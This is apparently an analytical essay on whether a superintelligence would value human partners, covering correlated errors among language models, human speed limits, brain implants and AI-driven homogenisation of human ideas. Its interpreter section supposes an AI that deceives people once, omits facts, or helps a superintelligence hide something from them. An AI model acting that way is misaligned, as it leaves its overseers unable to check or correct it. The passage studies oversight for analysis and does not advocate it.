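Separately built AIs often share blind spots, judging by models from competing companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

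Several later studies found high correlations on other tasks:

- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases.
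- *Hidden Clones* (2026) concerns 17 models that answer questions about images. Their errors overlapped so much that the 17 were worth fewer than three independent voters.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

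Some of these figures exaggerate the similarity of the models' reasoning. Spiro measures error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had reasoned differently. The human range also comes from other research, so it isn't closely comparable with the models' figures.

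Some pairs of AI models are much less correlated than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 for most of its models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that performed best. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker, openly available one. A superintelligence might therefore get some independent advice by keeping older and weaker AIs, without needing people. But the weaker models were less accurate, and adding more independent judges did not always improve the majority's verdict.

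Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that two sets of models can have the same accuracies and the same pairwise correlations but different rates of failing together. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent predicted from the pairwise correlations. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have solved those 17. People had solved them, since the problems come from contests for school students. Errors in the answer key or the grading could account for some of the failures, and 17 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion, but an outsider would be most valuable on questions that every model gets wrong.

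The similarity extends to tasks with no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 replies to each from every model. They converted each reply to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the similarity between replies on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river, and less often to a weaver.

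In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these results do not establish the conclusion. Jiang and colleagues had compared replies to the same request with replies to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less similar. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of those pairs also scored above 0.8 for similarity. Replies in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5 per cent of the replies about time mentioned a river, but the replies also compared time to 36 other things, including a pickpocket and a glacier. They also found that changing the wording of the request reliably increased variety.

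Kim and colleagues' most important objection for this question is that Jiang and colleagues collected no human replies for comparison. A thousand people might also say that time is a river. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) that did include people. It found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were.

This research supports the claim that separately built AIs can share blind spots, but none of the companies was trying to make its model different from the others. They used similar methods and much of the same text, and wanted similar products. A superintelligence seeking variety could change all three. The shared text also weakens the case that people offer an outside view. Spiro found that, before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same topics as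 the models, which suggests that the models had learned human biases. That result rests on only five topics and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Better models tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and there are two possible explanations. Training may be leading all models towards one way of thinking, in which case people would become more valuable because they think differently. Or the remaining errors may be on questions that are hard or misleading for everyone, in which case people would get them wrong too.

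### Human contributions to AI research

AI research is a more demanding test than a questionnaire, because part of the work is deciding what to try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared AI agents with human researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train bad habits, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. Each team worked on one of ten habits for up to 48 hours, and each attempt involved about half an hour of training. The 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each on proposals covering seven of the habits. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the problems.

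The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the human proposals closed 20 per cent. But only the agents could test and revise their ideas. Their figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. The study therefore does not present this as a direct comparison.

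A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to the value of human ideas. Thirty teams of agents started from a human researcher's proposal and thirty chose their own direction. On these problems, the two groups did about equally well, and giving each of five agents a different human idea made no measurable improvement either.

Left to themselves, the agents were not very inventive, and 98 per cent of their methods on flattery were versions of one published technique. When the experimenters accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on flattery and from 42 to 66 on power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In a separate test of behaviour, the novel method worked much better on power-seeking but worse on flattery. This is limited support for Yudkowsky and Soares, since a simple filter made the AI's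 ideas more novel than people's, as rated by another AI. But an idea can be new to the literature without coming from a mind with different blind spots.

The agents also relied on what people had published. When they worked on flattery without first surveying the literature, they closed about 21 per cent of the gap instead of 29, though each figure comes from a single run. People had also chosen the problems and built the tests. The study covers only problems where methods can be tested against a benchmark, and its results may not carry over to research whose success is hard to measure.

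OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents, using an AI classifier to review them. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still set research priorities, judged results and decided whether to release systems. But the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July.

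Some interventions may have corrected the agent's reasoning, but another AI might have spotted the same mistakes. Others may only have clarified what the researcher wanted. An intervention therefore doesn't prove that a person supplied something no AI could. People also set priorities at OpenAI partly because the company wants to keep control of its research. That would be a reason to keep them in charge even if agents chose better projects.

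### What would settle the matter

None of these studies compares people with AIs deliberately designed to think differently. A direct test would pair the strongest available AI with human advisers in one version and, for the same budget, with AI advisers built with different data and training methods in another. Both versions would have to set the method for combining advice beforehand, because the perfect referee in Shi and colleagues' study shows how large a potential gain can be even when no one can achieve it. The test should include questions that every ordinary model gets wrong, and tasks that require finding a good question rather than answering one. Judges would need later results to tell which of the new questions were fruitful.

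Researchers would then need to repeat the test with each new generation of AI. If the human advisers' advantage disappeared, or varied AIs overtook them, as better programs overtook human help in chess, the result would favour Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If people kept correctly answering some questions that AIs of every design got wrong, the argument for partnership would be much stronger.

Even many such results would not show what a superintelligence could build, since it might find new ways to create minds. A superintelligence could run the test itself, but it would need living people to do so. It could find many of its errors without them by checking its predictions against experiments. Human advisers would be hardest to replace on questions that no experiment can answer quickly, such as whether to take an irreversible step, but the AI would also find it hardest to judge their advice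 on those questions.

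## Whether partnership would require augmenting people

Even if some human advice stayed useful, people might be too slow or too limited to take part in a superintelligence's work. The ability they would need depends on what taking part means. A patient contributes to an operation by telling the surgeon where it hurts. She can consent to it if she knows the surgeon's plan, the risks and her alternatives. She would match the surgeon only if she could perform the operation herself.

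Partnership as defined here requires people to contribute, to be able to refuse and to have some effect on the outcome. They don't need to match the AI's abilities, and few partnerships between people are equal in that way. Consent is the difficult requirement, because someone who doesn't understand a plan can still refuse it, but only by guessing. If she agrees to everything because she can't follow it, she has no real control.

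### How slow people are

Unaugmented people could not match a superintelligence's speed. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information human behaviour carries, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, that includes which keys she strikes but not how hard she strikes them. An expert types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The typist therefore works at about 10 bits a second.

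The rate is low even when finger speed does not limit it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised his in about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second. Most of the other activities in the survey fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. Zheng and Meister link the limit to people's inability to think about more than one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

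A person who produces 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 26 megabytes in a year. A single copy of a current language model can typically produce around 100 tokens a second, or about 400 characters. At one bit per character, that is 400 bits a second, so the model would match the person's yearly output in about six days. By Zheng and Meister's figures, people read at 28 to 45 bits a second, so about ten people would have to read without a break to keep up with one copy, and AI companies run many copies at once.

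The comparison is rough, because a model can produce a lot of predictable text that carries less than one bit per character. The human figure also leaves out unconscious signals. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give a far higher rate, though he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. Bits also don't measure how important information is. A yes or no answer carries at most one bit whether the question is about lunch or about going to war.

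### Serving ants

Humans' limited understanding might be harder to overcome than their limited speed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants the way people hope a superintelligence would serve humanity. The humans try to do what the ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. Seven short "memoirs" describe what happens under different rules.

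| Memoir | What the humans do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | They never develop science, and a disease they don't understand destroys colonies |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | Study freely, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify a deadly fungus, and colonies collapse anyway |
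| 4 | Give the ants information, but never intervene | They can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection |
| 5 | Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise | They turn infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ant hill and other "sacred" things unchanged | They spread through the galaxy to protect ants that don't know what a planet is |
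| 7 | Work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council gives up asking the ants and sends some of them off at nearly the speed of light |

Conitzer's subject is how to direct a superintelligence, but the memoirs are just as discouraging about an AI that wanted human partners. In the fourth, the humans tell the ants what they can, but the ants still cannot decide what to do about the fungus because they have no concept of infection. In the seventh, the humans go to great lengths to respect the ants' wishes, but the ants have no wishes about relativity. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what they would want, since ants that could understand the question would be different from the ants that exist. The humans can preserve these ants, but cannot make them partners even if they want to.

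The argument for augmenting people is by analogy with ants, which could choose between treatments if they could learn about infection. Conitzer rules out augmentation by assuming that people's brains stay roughly as they are. Augmentation might also remove the differences that made people useful.

The analogy may exaggerate the gap. People cannot perceive germs with their unaided senses, but they developed the concept and now teach it to children, whereas ants cannot acquire it. The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Conitzer accepts that language, culture and help from AI might extend human understanding a long way, but sees no reason to be confident that it would reach everything important. He points out that quantum physics is still counterintuitive after a century.

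Even if Deutsch is right, understanding takes time. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed information at the human limit for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The single copy of a language model in the earlier comparison would produce that much in about two and a half years.

### Small contributions

People can contribute to a partnership with a superintelligence without augmentation, because they can tell it things it doesn't know even if they can't keep up with it. A witness can settle a trial by saying which of two men she saw, and a patient may be the only one who can say whether something still hurts. Each of these answers carries one bit, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one option out of about a million. However, unaugmented advice might be of little use to a superintelligence on most questions.

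But these contributions are a weak basis for a lasting partnership. A witness who has testified may have nothing more to offer, and an AI with a good enough brain scanner might not need to ask the patient. Conitzer describes one situation in which people would keep a role, where an AI is far more intelligent than people but has no access to what it is like to be human, so it still needs them to tell it. But the AI would mainly need that information if it was trying to act as people would like, so this role depends on it already wanting to serve them.

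A vote is useful in a different way, because people use it to decide something rather than to report a fact. An AI that could predict every vote perfectly would learn nothing from an election, so it would have no reason to hold one if it only wanted information. It would have a reason if it valued consent, because cancelling the election would take away people's power to decide.

Choosing the questions people answer gives an AI a great deal of power. Twenty yes-or-no answers can select one of a million plans, but if the AI has left out every plan that people would like, they will end up with one they dislike. To consent, people need to know what the options mean and which plans the AI has left out.

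### Checking an interpreter

An AI interpreter could explain a superintelligence's plans in human terms and carry people's replies back. People already rely on doctors to explain scans and lawyers to explain contracts. Most patients can't check a doctor's reasoning, but they can get a second opinion, look at her record and sue her if she deceives them. People would need comparable protections against a bad interpreter.

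Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step. If a superintelligence sent them a proof ten million lines long, they could rely on it without following it. They would only have to check that the theorem and its definitions stated what they meant to prove. But no such program can confirm that a new form of government would make people happy.

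People could check a sample of the interpreter's statements about such a plan. Suppose it makes 10,000 statements and 1 per cent are false. Checking 100 at random has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one falsehood. But if only one statement is false, the same check has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, even if it is the one that matters. An interpreter can also mislead people without making any false statements, by leaving something out.

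Several interpreters could look for faults in one another's accounts, so that people would only have to judge the arguments. This works best if the interpreters make different mistakes, but current models from competing companies often make the same ones. If all the interpreters learned from the superintelligence, they might also share its errors or help it hide something.

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to doubt that people could judge the arguments. They argue that people who asked an AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe would have no way to check whether its proposal would work, and that an AI able to solve the problem would be smart enough to be dangerous. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept believing that they had learned to make gold. An interpreter raises a similar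 difficulty, because one simple enough for people to understand thoroughly may not be able to follow the superintelligence, and one that can follow it may be almost as hard to check as the superintelligence.

If an interpreter had correctly described the effects of a thousand small policies, people would have reason to trust it about the next one, but less reason to trust it about a much larger or irreversible step, especially if it could gain from deceiving them just once.

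### Leaving the means to the AI

People would have less to check if they decided what they wanted and let the AI work out how to achieve it. A client can ask an architect for a warm, bright house without knowing how to calculate the load on a beam.

But the means often raise new questions about the ends. In Conitzer's second memoir, the humans kill plenty of anteaters, but the ants would have objected to the farms if they could have understood them. Someone who asks an AI to cure her dementia might want to be consulted again if the cure would replace her lost memories with plausible inventions. She would still depend on the AI as an interpreter, because it would have to recognise that this was a question for her and explain it.

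People could also forbid the AI to change certain things, as in the sixth memoir. That would protect what they already valued but might rule out improvements they would have welcomed. Ants, for example, might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. Conitzer grants that people might accept such limits, as long as they acknowledge what they are giving up.

Unaugmented people could be junior partners in decisions whose consequences they could recognise and reverse. If a plan depended on ideas they were unable to learn, they could refuse it, but to accept it they would have to trust the AI. They would need augmentation to give informed consent.

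### Methods of augmentation

AI tools already in wide use help people search, calculate and write faster, but someone still has to decide which results to accept. That person's speed limits the work unless they accept some results unchecked, which leaves the judgement to the tool. Tools that interpret a superintelligence's plans for people raise the same problem, because someone would have to check their explanations.

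Brain implants have made progress as medical devices. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man paralysed by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates which sounds he intends and finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

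Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the latest software got more than 99 per cent of the words right. Everyday use was less accurate: he rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely correct at once and corrected another 13 per cent himself, while 26 per cent were mostly correct.

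Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in its trials by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In October it announced that one person with ALS had reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) calls this result preliminary and notes that it has no scientific or regulatory certification. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a different system, which decodes attempted finger movements on a keyboard. The faster of its two users typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong.

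The table converts these speeds to bits using Zheng and Meister's method for the typist, which counts five characters per word and one bit per character. It doesn't account for errors, so it slightly overstates the implants' bit rates.

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable English narration | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink speech implant, one participant | 75 | 6 |
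| Speech implant in Card and colleagues' study | 56 | 5 |
| Typing implant, faster participant | 22 | 2 |

All three implants restore an ability lost to paralysis, which greatly benefits their users. Communicating through them is still much slower than ordinary speech, so they are not evidence that an implant could help a healthy person communicate faster.

Augmenting people genetically would be slow. Parents using IVF can already select embryos by genetic scores that weakly predict intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better genetic data may have increased that figure, but the children would still take about twenty years to grow up. Gene editing might do more, but intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody can yet edit so many safely.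 Yudkowsky and Soares have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising near-term approaches, but consider the prospects very uncertain themselves.

Mind uploading means copying the structure of a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. In principle, it could let people think faster. A mind running a hundred times faster would produce about 1,000 bits a second, even if it still had one thought at a time. Uploading is also the method furthest from being achieved. In 2024 a large collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map leaves out much of the chemistry that affects how neurons behave. Philosophers also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person or would be conscious.

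### Merging with AI

Musk wants implants to do much more than restore speech. In 2018 he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was to make a connection to the brain fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI". He thought people had a "bandwidth problem" because their fingers were too slow for communicating with a computer. On 30 October 2026 he promised that within a few years the output of Neuralink's implant would be vastly faster than the fastest speech or typing. If he is right, people and AI could exchange thoughts almost as quickly as a person thinks.

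Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this plan "the Musk illusion". People feel that their inner life is far richer than what they can express because they could think about any of a huge number of things in the next second, but they think about only one at a time. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

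The biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang is less dismissive in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). Jiang grants that more electrodes can reduce errors and save effort, and leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of thought. But Jiang distinguishes what a computer can read in a brain from what a person means to say. A word may be active in someone's brain because she is reading it, considering it or trying not to say it. It becomes her statement only when she selects and confirms it, which takes time. An AI that detected momentary approval in her brain would therefore have learned something about her without obtaining her consent.

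In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject merging with machines as a way to keep up. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Ford Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible, but engineers would build the car first, even if others had started work on the horse twenty years earlier. Screens already deliver words to the brain very efficiently, so an implant would speed up learning only if it could fit new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain represents those. And if an implant let someone control ten computers at once, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster.

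This is a convincing objection to merging as a way for people to match a superintelligence. It matters less for consent, since people can understand a plan without being able to produce it as quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares favour augmentation for a related reason. They hope people somewhat more able than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and could tell a real solution to AI safety from one that only looked right. They expect such people to keep ordinary human motives, though they admit an enhanced group might try to seize power. They also think the work could take decades, so they want governments to stop the race to superintelligence first.

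The cyborg-horse argument assumes that people would have to invent the augmentation themselves. An existing superintelligence that wanted human partners could invent it for them, perhaps quickly. People would then judge the AI's plans with abilities that the AI had designed. Someone augmented this way might feel that she understood a plan but have no independent way to tell whether she did.

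## Whether augmentation would reduce human diversity

The dilemma about augmentation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence will want human partners only if their thinking differs from its own in ways that help it.
2. People can take part in its work only after augmentation.
3. Augmentation strong enough for this would remove the differences that help it.
4. A superintelligence will therefore not want human partners.

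The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to deny at least one of them.

| Reply | Premise it denies |
|---|---|
| The AI cares about people, or values their consent | 1 |
| Unaugmented people can still report facts, vote and refuse | 2 |
| Some people stay as they are, and augmented people carry their ideas to the AI | 2 |
| People adopt many unlike augmentations | 3 |
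| Tools encourage people to disagree | 3 |
| Augmentation opens new kinds of mind | 3 |

Anyone who hopes that people will contribute substantially to a superintelligence's thinking, and that it will want those contributions for its own purposes, has to answer premise 3. More modest hopes for partnership don't require an answer, because a caring AI might want human partners even if they contributed little, and people can report what they have seen without implants.

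### Similarity to other people and similarity to the AI

Homogenisation means that people's ideas, methods or errors become more alike. It can happen without people becoming more like an AI. For example, a thousand mathematicians taught by the same eccentric teacher might think alike but still notice what a superintelligence had missed. If each had instead learned a different part of the superintelligence's own methods, they might differ a great deal from one another but notice nothing it had missed.

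The formula for combining two estimates shows how much this matters. As before, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the figures for people are invented.

| Person | Standard deviation of errors | Correlation with the AI's errors | Best weight | Reduction in the AI's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaugmented | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Augmented | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Augmented | 2 | 0.3 | 0.11 | 4% |
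| Augmented | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | None |

If augmentation made people five times as accurate and left their errors independent of the AI's, they would be about twenty times as useful to the AI. If the same gain in accuracy came with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors and the AI's, they would be useless to it. At a correlation of about 0.41, an augmented person would be worth the same 1 per cent as an unaugmented person with independent errors. Augmentation could therefore greatly strengthen the AI's motive for partnership or destroy it, depending on how people do it.

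Homogenisation among people does less damage than people coming to share the AI's errors. Suppose the AI consults a very large crowd of augmented people whose errors are independent of its own and have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. The crowd reduces the AI's error variance by about 56 per cent. If everyone in the crowd made exactly the same errors, the crowd would still reduce it by 20 per cent, as much as one person would. If each person's errors instead had a correlation of 0.5 with the AI's, the crowd would not reduce it at all, however much its members differed from one another.

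Augmentation makes people more useful to the AI only if it improves what they work out for themselves, because people can also become more accurate by relying on the AI's answers. Suppose an unaugmented person replaces her own guess with a blend of 90 per cent the AI's guess and 10 per cent her own. The standard deviation of her errors falls from 10 to about 1.3, but the AI still gains only 1 per cent from consulting her, because all it can learn from the blend is her original guess. If she stops forming a guess of her own and repeats the AI's, it gains nothing.

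### Four ways people could become alike

If everyone relies on the same AI model, they will share its mistakes. Suppose two people make independent errors, and each averages her guess with that of a shared tool that is equally accurate and errs independently of both. Each person's error variance halves, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0 to 0.5. The tool can also pull people in a particular direction. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) describes a study in which Indian writers who used suggestions from a Western language model shifted towards Western styles of writing. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one model rewrote scientific abstracts. The rewriting weakened traces of the writers' native languages by more than those traces changed between abstracts from before and after language models spread.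 The researchers regard this effect as an upper bound, since real writers use such tools selectively. Using different suppliers would only partly help, because models from competing companies share many errors. If a superintelligence supplied all the tools, people would become more like it as well as more like one another.

Augmentation could also reduce diversity if everyone pursued the same target. Suppose every couple using IVF chose, from ten embryos, the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The variance in scores that arises by chance among children of the same parents would fall to about a third of its former level. Intelligence itself would vary almost as much as before, because present scores predict it weakly, and two people of equal intelligence can still think in different ways. The greater danger is losing traits that the target leaves out. If a test rewards quick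 answers to well-defined questions, selection for high scores might gradually eliminate people who answer slowly because they first consider whether the question is a good one. A shared target would make people more like the AI only if the target itself favoured resemblance to it, for instance if engineers tuned brain implants by rewarding agreement with the AI's judgements.

Competition can spread one augmentation through a population even if nobody wants uniformity. Suppose a popular implant cuts the standard deviation of each user's errors to 2, but gives users' errors a correlation of 0.8. Various less popular implants cut the standard deviation only to 2.5, but with a correlation of 0.2 among their users' errors. Anyone who wants to be as accurate as possible will choose the popular implant, and an employer who judges applicants one at a time will prefer those who have it. But if people's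 errors are independent of the AI's, a large crowd with varied implants would reduce the AI's error variance by 44 per cent, compared with only 24 per cent for a crowd with the popular implant.

Evidence from Go suggests that opting out of augmentation would be hard. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite players, describes a natural experiment with Go players in the Korean army. They had no access to the programs that followed AlphaGo and did not improve significantly, while their civilian peers did.

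Constant communication could make people more alike even without AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyses 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. It measures variety by the effective number of openings, the number of equally popular openings that would be as unpredictable as the real mixture. After the Second World War, variety was highest when players formed many small communities. It fell as these gave way to a few very large ones, and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Criticism of a move also spread quickly. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a reply in one opening, and professionals soon stopped playing it, even though it had a respectable record.

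This evidence is a correlation over a few centuries of a single game, and much else changed in that time. But it fits the idea that unusual methods have time to develop in separate groups before everyone compares them with the standard ones. Implants that let people share thoughts would merge such groups more completely than the internet has. People who copied one another in this way would not necessarily become more like an AI, unless the AI shared its thoughts with them too.

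### Experiments with writing and ideas

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI and human diversity, which used GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one story idea from the model, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories also became more similar to one another. As a share of the full range of similarity scores among unaided writers, the increase was 10.7 per cent with access to one idea and 8.9 per cent with access to five. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better with AI while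 the group produces a narrower range of stories.

Aided stories were also about 5 per cent more similar to the AI's ideas. Doshi and Hauser compared the story of anyone who had requested an idea with the first idea that person received, and each unaided story with a random AI idea on the same topic. The result shows that writers stayed close to a particular suggestion. It doesn't show that they had begun to think like the AI, or what they would have written later without a suggestion.

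Later work mostly agrees that AI assistance makes people's ideas more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools six comparisons with 1,017 participants and estimates the loss of diversity at 0.86 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), though six comparisons are very few. There is more evidence about ideas that come from AI alone. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), these were less varied than human ideas in all five datasets, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. But such figures don't measure how AI affects people. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier research, most of which compares text by AI alone with text by people alone.

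It also matters whether people's ideas become similar or only their wording. A superintelligence would lose little if people phrased their objections in the same way but still objected to different things. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, tried to separate the two kinds of similarity in programs submitted to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The code itself became more alike as AI assistants spread, but Burtch found no evidence that the contestants' approaches converged. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a study of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which similarly found that AI made writing more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same.

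*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which models influenced the views and judgements people expressed as well as their style. If many people's judgements shift towards a model's, their errors will probably become more correlated with the model's.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) objects that the usual numerical measure of similarity between texts responds first to their length. Some of the reported convergence may therefore mean only that AI leads people to write texts of similar length.

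### When AI ideas made people's ideas more varied

AI can also have the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers to think of creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each volunteer saw example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier volunteers. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT, and these were either labelled as AI ideas or left unlabelled. Each answer became an example for later volunteers, so ideas could spread along chains of 20 people.

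The groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied answers than the control group, but not more creative ones. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every pair of answers in one group is further apart than every pair in the other, the effect on variety was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without. Variety fell over the course of a chain in the control group but not in the groups that saw many AI ideas, probably because people who saw only one another's ideas gradually converged, and ideas from outside interrupted this.

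The result depends on people already copying one another and on the AI being an outsider to the group. The volunteers also read ideas from GPT-3.5 but did not work with it. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that reading AI ideas may increase variety even if writing with an AI reduces it.

But the experiment measured variety among people. Someone who adapted an AI's idea would make the group's ideas more varied while making their own more like the AI's. The experiment could therefore disappoint someone who hoped that a superintelligence would want human advice, even if it encouraged people who hoped to preserve a varied culture.

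### Chess and Go after superhuman programs

Games offer longer records than laboratory experiments, and the AI in them is far better than people. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) studied 52,000 players on the chess website Lichess over more than five years. Players there can ask a program to review a finished game and point out mistakes. Riedl and Bogert compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each of 42 updates to the site. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after the 24 updates that concerned the review feature and rose by 0.19 after the other 18. The estimated fall is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), although it is larger and statistically stronger with 30-day windows. They also identified the review-feature updates crudely, by whether the release notes contained the word "analysis".

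Players who used the reviews more were also more likely to repeat their openings. But Riedl and Bogert found that, after adjusting for motivation, the reviews had no average effect on performance. If that is right, the players lost variety without gaining accuracy, which would make their advice less useful to a superintelligence.

The evidence from Go seems more encouraging. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision and compared the chances of winning after the human move and after the program's choice. They also recorded how early in each game the players produced a sequence of moves not seen in previous games. The quality of play had barely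 changed for 66 years. After 2016 it improved sharply, and new sequences began to appear earlier in games.

The players did more than memorise the program's moves. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and Shin and colleagues found much the same improvement in those moves alone. New moves that differed from the program's choice also came earlier than before. A superhuman AI can thus help people to find things for themselves, and this kind of augmentation could make them more useful to it.

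However, a move that is new to history can still be one that every professional now plays. Beheim's longer record shows only a moderate increase in the variety of openings after AlphaGo, and a burst of change that peaked in 2018 and then subsided. The quality scores also came from KataGo, so a good human move that it rated too low would count as a mistake.

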